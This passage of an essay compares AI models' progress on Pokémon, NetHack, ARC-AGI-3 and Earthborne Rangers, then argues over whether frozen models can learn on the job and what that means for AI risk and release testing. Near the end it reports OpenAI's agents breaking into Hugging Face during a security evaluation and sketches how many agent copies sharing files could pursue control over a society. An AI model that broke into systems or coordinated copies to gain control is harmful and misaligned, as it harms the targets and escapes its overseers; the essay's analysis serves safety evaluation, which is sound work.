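| Progress, as hours of human play | 2.5 to 3 | About 0.7 to 1 |
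| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Output tokens per turn | 257 | 461 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |

Fable 5 made about a third as much progress in the fan-made game while writing 80% more. It updated its notes about as often in both games, so less frequent note-taking doesn't explain the gap. But Hu acknowledges that the fan-made game opens with a much harder maze, so part of the threefold gap comes from the difference in difficulty. Each column also reports only a single run.

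Hu's other comparison is weaker. Fable 5 failed three times to cross an early road in Crystal, and Hu attributes this to a vaguer memory of that region. But Crystal is also well documented, and two other models had finished it by the end of 2025. The road may have been hard for this model to see, or the run may have been unlucky.

Fable 5 learned during both games. In FireRed it bumped into a ledge, found a gap and noted that ledges can only be crossed downwards. It followed that rule for the rest of the run, long after the original screenshots had left its context. In the fan-made game it lost to a fellow recruit, wrote a plan for a rematch, trained and won. But it also walked past a Pokémon Center, where players heal their creatures, and couldn't find the building hours later when a quest sent it there.

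Walkthroughs didn't prevent many of the worst errors in the official games. In the Silph Co. building, Opus 4.5 needed a key that lay on the floor. It took just over 50,000 steps to get through because it treated items on the ground as worthless and often mistook the key for a person. Some Claude models could recall that the fifth floor had a key, but that doesn't help a model that fails to recognise the key on the screen.

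Some errors came from prior knowledge that didn't apply to this version of the game or to the harness. In later Pokémon games, healing centres have red roofs and shops have blue ones. In the coloured version of Red that the models play, every roof in Cerulean City is blue, and Opus 4.7 walked past a building labelled "Poké" because it mistook the building for a shop. It also made a long trip to learn a move that lights up a dark tunnel. The trip would have made sense for a human player, but the harness already marked the tiles the model could walk on.

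Other failures involved memory. According to another viewer, Opus 4.6 once noted what a Victory Road switch looked like, and the note helped with later puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying its files. Note-taking still improved between generations. Hu cites Anthropic's comparison at 14,000 steps, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and was stuck in the second town, while Opus 4.6 had ten files, arranged in folders, and had earned three badges. One of those ten files held lessons from the model's own failures, which a walkthrough could not have supplied.

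### Four games compared

The table below compares the first and latest results for each game. NetHack has two rows because its leaderboard results and its first win came under very different conditions.

| Game | First result | Latest result | Measure | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | Early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the third gym | By July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol finished FireRed | Story progress | From memory data and navigation to vision only |
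| NetHack, leaderboard | November 2024: o1-preview, 1.57% on average | Autumn 2026: GPT-6 Astra, 20.61% in the best of five games | Progression score | BALROG |
| NetHack, any harness | January 2026: GPT-5.2, 12.56% in the best of 37 games | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra won on its third attempt | Progression score, then a win | Glyphbox, then Astra's own tools and the game's source code |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, 0.5% | November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2, 81.2% | RHAE, semi-private games | Standard |
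| Earthborne Rangers | July 2026: three models far below the expert's 20 objectives | Since September 2026: frontier models above the median human on average | Objectives out of 21 | Notes and compaction, with one card banned since September |

In these examples, scores on unfamiliar games did not improve more slowly than scores on a familiar one. Models had to discover the rules of ARC-AGI-3, yet scores under the Standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7%, achieved by GPT-6 Astra, in just over five months. NetHack's rules are on the internet, but its leaderboard moved only about 19 points in nearly two years, and that figure compares an average with a best game. On Earthborne Rangers, an obscure game, models went from flat scores to above the human median in about two months.

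Unfamiliarity can still make a game harder for the models available at any given time, as the fan-made Pokémon game suggests. Scores on an unfamiliar game may start lower because models lack a guide, then rise quickly as later models get better at finding rules. Familiarity may therefore raise the starting score more than the rate of improvement.

### Length, death and hidden information

Small errors matter a lot in NetHack because a game is long and death ends it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of dying in each 1,000 turns. Astra's winning game lasted 37,140 turns, and this model would survive that long only 2% of the time (0.9³⁷). Halving the risk to 5% would raise its chance of survival to 15%, so it would still lose most of its games. With a 1% risk, it would survive 69% of the time.

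A lost battle in Pokémon sends the player back to a healing centre with less money. If a player failed one attempt in ten and repeated the stretch each time, a game of 37 stretches would take about 41 attempts. The same error rate that makes a NetHack win very unlikely makes a Pokémon game only 11% longer. This is why Opus 4.5 could keep making mistakes for 200,000 steps and still reach the last cave.

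Permanent death matters much less in a short game. A run of Slay the Spire, a documented card game, also ends when the player's character dies, but it is far shorter than a run of NetHack. Chen found that frontier models now win up to 20% of Slay the Spire runs even at the hardest setting.

Hidden information does not explain well why NetHack scores rose more slowly, because ARC-AGI-3 hides more, including the goal, and its scores rose fastest. Slay the Spire and Earthborne Rangers also hide which card comes next. Hidden information probably lowers scores most when finding something out can kill the character, as drinking an unknown potion can in NetHack. An ARC-AGI-3 player who tries the wrong switch loses some actions and can restart the level.

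Results from two other games support the idea that length matters, but not that permanent death is always the reason. GPT-6 Astra finished Portal, a puzzle game, in about 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The same model failed to finish Minecraft in 141 hours, though it got further than any other AI system had. It spent several of those hours growing potatoes after an explosion, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*. Players come back after dying in Minecraft's ordinary mode, so the model may have struggled because it lost equipment or because the game has no fixed sequence of goals.

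BALROG's standard agent also has a short memory, which could have slowed progress on the leaderboard in any game. The evidence is too limited to show how much each cause contributes, because it covers only a handful of games and no two differ in just one feature. It does fit the combination of length and permanent death better than it fits unfamiliarity.

### Why the slopes can't be compared directly

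The four measures reward different things. A Pokémon run counts as finished however long it takes, while ARC-AGI-3 penalises every wasted action. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed more than 800 hours to finish Blue. Hu puts a human playthrough of FireRed, which has much the same story, at about 25 hours. If testers scored time the way RHAE scores actions, Gemini's run would earn (25/800)², or about 0.1%. Hours are a harsher measure than actions because they include the model's thinking time, but the example shows that a completed game can score close to zero under another formula.

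Squaring also makes early progress hard to see. If four successive models finish every level of an ARC-AGI-3 game using eight, four, two and one times as many actions as the human baseline, each is twice as efficient as the one before.

| Actions compared with the baseline | RHAE | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 1.6% | |
| 4 times | 6.3% | 4.7 points |
| 2 times | 25% | 18.7 points |
| Equal | 100% | 75 points |

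The progress is steady, but the chart shows almost no gain and then a surge. ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the baseline number of actions, so under its rules the first model would score zero and the contrast would be sharper. A similar effect may partly explain why ARC-AGI-3 scores were flat in spring 2026 and rose steeply that summer. NetHack's scale is also uneven, with little credit for the first dungeon levels.

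The conditions also changed over time. Claude's Pokémon harness lost its critic and gained a zoom tool, and nobody has run the older models in the newer version. In late July, Epoch AI changed its main score for Earthborne Rangers from the average of the last fifth of playthroughs to the better of the last two. It warns that results before and after the change are not directly comparable, and the new method alone could have raised the line.

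Testers don't cover new models evenly either. ARC Prize has tested most major models close to their release, so its series of results is fairly dense. BALROG depends on people submitting results. A full Pokémon run is so long and expensive that each project mostly tests one company's models, and few runs are repeated. If a game goes untested for a year, gradual progress over that year will look like one jump when somebody next tests a model on it.

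Progress curves also flatten as scores approach the maximum. Once models finish Pokémon, they can show further improvement only by playing faster, costing less or needing less help from the harness. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which left later models almost no room to improve. Scores on NetHack's leaderboard can still rise by about 80 points.

### Time to human-level play

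It is fairer to compare games by how long models took to go from the first serious attempt to human-level play. This avoids comparing a percentage of dungeon progress with a percentage of efficiency, though it requires choosing a human standard for each game.

The natural standard for Pokémon is finishing the game, since ordinary children do that. For ARC-AGI-3, it can be the average tester's score, which OpenAI estimates at 48%, and for Earthborne Rangers, the median result among Epoch AI's volunteers. The NetHack entry below uses winning, a much stricter standard because most human games end in death.

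| Game | First serious attempt | Human standard reached | Time taken | Months after June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon, with maps and helpers | June 2024 | May 2025 | 11 months | 11 |
| Pokémon, from screenshots | June 2024 | June 2026 | 24 months | 24 |
| NetHack, a single win | November 2024 | September 2026 | 22 months | 27 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 months | 27 |
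| Earthborne Rangers | July 2026 | September 2026 | 2 months | 27 |

Progress on NetHack looks slow partly because models are compared with a winner, and they would match a typical player much earlier. Half of all human games reach the median depth, so BALROG's formula scores that depth at twice the overall share of games won. If 1% of the recorded games were wins, the median game would score about 2% for depth. GPT-6 Astra averaged at least 4.1% on the leaderboard, and o1-preview's 1.57% in 2024 would have been close to the median.

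The "time taken" column is also flawed because it depends on when each test was built. A test built in 2026 is first tried on much stronger models than one built in 2024. Earthborne Rangers took two months largely because nobody had published a serious attempt before July. ARC-AGI-3's five months would be at least eight if counted from the 2025 preview contest, whose games were an early version of the test.

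The last column removes this problem by counting from the same month for every game. Models reached the standards for NetHack, ARC-AGI-3 and Earthborne Rangers in September 2026, around the release of GPT-6 Astra. They reached the standard for Pokémon 16 months earlier with maps and helpers, but only three months earlier from screenshots alone, so most of the 16-month lead came from engineering. The remaining three months are a rough guide to how much familiarity with Pokémon helped, since they span only one or two releases of leading models and the model that won NetHack could consult the game's source code.

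## What the results imply for the claim that frozen models cannot learn on the job

If unfamiliar rules delay frozen models by only a few months, as the comparison with Pokémon suggests, they are a weak safeguard. One sceptical argument about AI risk treats them as a strong one. It has three steps:

1. A dangerous general agent would have to master situations it was not trained for.
2. A frozen model cannot do this by learning from experience.
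3. Frozen models are therefore limited in the danger they pose.

*AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), a University of Bath press release about research done with the Technical University of Darmstadt, says that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills, meaning they pose no existential threat". It adds that they cannot master new skills without explicit instruction, and so remain controllable, predictable and safe.

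More people accept the premises than the conclusion. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds a "big world hypothesis", summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, no amount of training in advance would cover everything an agent will meet, so the agent has to keep updating its picture of the world.

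In March 2026 ARC Prize doubted that models could handle what their training had not covered. *ARC-AGI-3* said that reasoning models can automate work in fields where the model already has enough knowledge and its answers can be checked exactly. The paper took this as strong evidence that a model's reasoning is tied to its knowledge, whereas human reasoning is not. It considered machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" still far out of reach.

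In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". Continual learning means improving through experience and keeping the improvement. Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated them five out of ten. A human editor would also have started badly but would have improved. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed with Patel that this was a problem.

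But a model that performs poorly as an employee can still be dangerous. In the same essay, Patel says it makes sense to prepare for a misaligned superintelligence in 2028, and gives even odds that AI will learn any white-collar job as well as a person by 2032. *ARC-AGI-3* concluded only that models fell short of general intelligence, not that they were safe.

### What the games refute

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a counterexample to the unqualified claim that frozen models can't learn from experience. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, so explicit instruction doesn't explain its success. It worked out the rules of private games, used them on later levels, and did much better when the harness preserved what it had found. Training on similar games may have helped, but it can't account for all of these results.

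The games are designed so that a model could know little about them in advance, so success at them weakens the claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that reasoning is tied to knowledge of the field. However, the games meet the paper's other condition, exact feedback, because they show when a level is complete. The results therefore provide little evidence about work where nobody can check the answer.

ARC Prize similarly limited its conclusions in September. It said that Astra had met the test's standard, but did not call the model a general intelligence. It noted that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

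Learning takes far fewer observations when the environment is deterministic. If pressing a switch opens a door once, it will open the door every time under the same conditions, so an agent can learn the rule from one observation and reject a wrong rule after one failure. By contrast, suppose an agent sells something by telephone, and a new pitch raises its success rate from 20% to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it would need roughly 1,100 calls with each pitch. An agent that drew a conclusion from the first ten calls would often be wrong.

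Closed-ended goals also help the player. An ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover the goal, but each level has one and ends when the player reaches it. An employee asked to improve a company's reputation has to decide what would count as an improvement, and it may be months before anyone can tell whether the work succeeded.

### Hours of practice and years of it

The results do not rule out a narrower claim, that frozen models cannot keep learning over long periods. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends this claim in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He distinguishes information, which lets an agent keep track of what is going on, from knowledge, which gives it new ways of understanding the world. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself, began with random moves and became an expert because its weights kept changing. Byrnes argues that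 no set of notes could give a 15-year-old what 20 years in a profession would.

In a thought experiment about frozen models, Byrnes imagines putting a huge textbook on an entirely new science into a model's context window without changing its weights. Byrnes thinks the model could "absolutely not" understand the field, criticise it and build on it. Byrnes also imagines a data centre full of human-level geniuses, sealed for the equivalent of a century. Real geniuses would emerge with new sciences and schools of philosophy, but Byrnes doubts that language models would. Byrnes grants, however, that future models might reproduce what the geniuses could do given only a minute.

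The games fall near the short end of that range. People usually finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in about eight minutes. The eight practice playthroughs in EBR-bench would take an experienced person 16 to 32 hours, which is less than 0.1% of the about 40,000 hours in the 20 years of full-time work Byrnes has in mind. Success at even the longer game therefore can't refute a claim about careers.

The claim is not well supported either. The textbook example rests on an intuition about what a model would do, and the line between information and knowledge is less sharp than it first appears. Astra's shorthand for s5i5 and its solvers for tu93 were new, if very small, ways of describing a world rather than just records of events, and Astra used them to plan. But nobody has shown that a frozen model can keep building on such discoveries for years.

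Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that language models can't reach superintelligence. The argument is about what a model with fixed weights can imitate, and a developer could always add a process that changes the weights.

### Whether notes can add up

*Prosaic Continual Learning* offers a more optimistic view of fixed weights, proposing that long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation could make an agent function as if it were learning on the job. This approach is appealing partly because the alternative, updating a model's weights during use, works badly at present. It often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old abilities. Byrnes reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also suggested longer context as a solution.

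Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letter. One student tries to play and fails, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student reads the instructions and tries a difficult piece without practice. Nobody learns the saxophone that way, however good the instructions become. Patel also describes a coding agent that undid a hard-won improvement after compaction because the summary left out the reason for the improvement.

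A complete log, like the one Fox and colleagues gave their agents, solves the problem with the summary, because the agent can later look up a reason the summary left out. The saxophone example is harder to answer, because some skills are very hard to put into words. In Epoch AI's strategy guides for Earthborne Rangers, explicit steps helped more than general advice, which suggests that notes work best for skills that someone can turn into a procedure.

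Another objection is that the model forgets everything at the end of a session, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories. Files largely make up for this, as the log did for the NetHack agents between deaths. They also have an advantage over an employee's memory, because nobody has to train a replacement when the first user leaves. Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, observes that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, the job is done.

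The main disagreement is over whether a frozen model can keep improving by adding to its notes. A person's hundredth lesson builds on the previous 99, which have changed how the person thinks. A frozen model has to rebuild its understanding from the record every time, and a longer record takes more work to search and contains more errors. If notes are enough, learning gain should keep growing as practice accumulates. If they help only on short tasks, it should level off well below expert performance.

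### From games to work

Epoch AI calls learning a game a reasonable proxy for learning a job or making a scientific discovery, because all three require working something out from scratch. This is plausible, but it needs evidence from actual work.

Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench around software engineering, radio monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, sales forecasting and poker. They asked two or three experts in each field whether the tasks were realistic. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in a database with cryptic labels. A column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more by using fewer, so it benefits from remembering what the labels mean.

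Halfway through, someone reorganises the database, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong. This often happens at work, but the rules of a deterministic puzzle never change. Asawa and colleagues found that models often stuck to early mistakes even when feedback showed their answers were wrong. Opus 4.7 made the same kind of error in ka59, when it carried a false theory of what clicking did into the next level. The games therefore seem to predict this kind of failure at work rather well.

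Game scores predict success less well. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 under the official setup. On Continual Learning Bench, with their full history in the context window, the same models achieved 20.1% and 19.5% of the possible improvement. A near-zero score on the games clearly did not mean that a model would learn nothing at work. Much of the difference is probably due to the harness, since the official ARC-AGI-3 setup discarded the models' reasoning.

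How much models learned also varied widely between types of work. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, captured 65.1% of the available improvement in sales forecasting and 43.6% in the database task. But the best overall system learned almost nothing from the disease studies, apparently because of misleading correlations, even though experts had judged the underlying pattern learnable. Clear feedback was not always enough for learning, since the same system also gained very little in software engineering, where tests and error messages give plenty of feedback.

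Asawa and colleagues also tested whether lessons survived a change in conditions by looking at the first problem after each change. GPT-5.4 with its full history improved while conditions stayed the same but showed almost no benefit on that first problem. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad kept old lessons best but adapted more slowly to new ones. This is early support for the view that notes carry lessons from one short task to the next, though it comes from models released by spring 2026 and from sequences of only tens of problems.

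More recent evidence is indirect. Astra's score jumped on ARC-AGI-3 but barely rose on Artificial Analysis's general index, and Willison quotes the organisation's finding that Astra is only two points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on its coding-agent index. Game scores are evidently a poor guide to overall ability. But such indexes mostly test what a model can do without practice, so they can't show whether Astra learns a job faster than Sol.

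Longer tests of work are starting to appear. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance's AI brand Doubao, sets tasks that run for at least 12 hours, and some run for more than 72. That is long enough for an agent to learn from its early mistakes, but far short of the six months Patel would give a new video editor. The most useful study would rank the same models by learning gain on games and on work, then check whether the two rankings match.

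### Danger in a familiar field

The sceptical argument may also be wrong to assume that a dangerous agent would have to learn, because in some fields a model might already know enough. Computer security is the clearest case, because it meets both conditions that *ARC-AGI-3* set for automation. Manuals, source code and reports of past flaws give a model extensive knowledge, and an attack gives exact feedback because it either works or fails. So even if a model's reasoning were completely tied to its training, it would still be good at hacking.

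OpenAI's own tests fit this. An attacker doesn't need to exploit every flaw, and Astra scored 39.0% even on the version of ExploitBench built from recent flaws. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Cal Newport treats the attack as typical of the harm to fear in the near future, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". This is a notable concession from a sceptic about superintelligence, because he gives up the idea that language models are inherently safe, though he still claims that their danger has a limit.

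That weaker claim is easier to defend. An agent trying to gain lasting control over a society would meet people who changed their defences, lied to it and cut off its resources in ways no training data described. It would probably have to learn for months with poor feedback, and the games provide no evidence that frozen models can do this. But many copies could each do a short, familiar part of the work and share what they found through files, so the limits on what one agent can learn wouldn't necessarily limit what a thousand could do together.

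Models also may not stay frozen. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that if progress with current methods stalled, laboratories would try alternatives they already had and might lose only a few months. A commenter on Byrnes's post points to one candidate, a method from the company Sakana that almost instantly turns a document into a small change to a model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning, but a safety case that depends on fixed weights could still become invalid when the next product is released.

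### What a short test misses

Epoch AI is concerned that on-the-job learning would let a model acquire dangerous abilities after release testers had approved it. A short test measures the model's score before practice, so it misses what the model gains by learning during use. For Claude Opus 5.5 at Earthborne Rangers, that gain was up to five objectives.

Running the short test many times doesn't solve this. Imagine a harmful task at which a model has a 2% chance of success on its first attempt. One version of the model never learns. The other learns from each failure, and its chance rises by two points every time, to 20% on the tenth attempt. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

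1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

where p₁ is the chance of success on the first attempt, and so on.

| Test | Model that doesn't learn | Model that learns |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2% | 2% |
| Ten attempts, each by a fresh copy | 18% | 18% |
| Ten attempts in a row by one copy with its memory | 18% | 69% |

Fresh copies all begin at 2%, so only the last test can distinguish the models. That test also has to give the model a memory at least as good as any a user could build. Otherwise it could understate the model's ability as badly as the original harness understated GPT-5.6 Sol's on ARC-AGI-3.

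Products change after release too. On September 29, 2026, weeks after Astra came out, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's safety report about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, according to the report's change log. An always-on agent accumulates far more experience than one that answers a question and closes. If learning depends on experience, such a product needs new tests even when the weights are the same.

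Frozen weights still help with safety because they keep what an agent has learned separate from the model. An operator can delete an agent's files to return it to the state that testers examined, and can sometimes read the files to see what it has learned. The operator could do neither if the learning were stored in weights. Reading what an agent has learned is harder when the provider's harness hides the reasoning. But files are easy to copy, so one agent's dangerous discovery could reach thousands of others in seconds.

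Testers can't let every model practise for six months before release, because its successor would be ready by then. But they can check whether the model's score is still rising when the test ends. If it is, the final score is only a lower limit on what the model could do with more practice.
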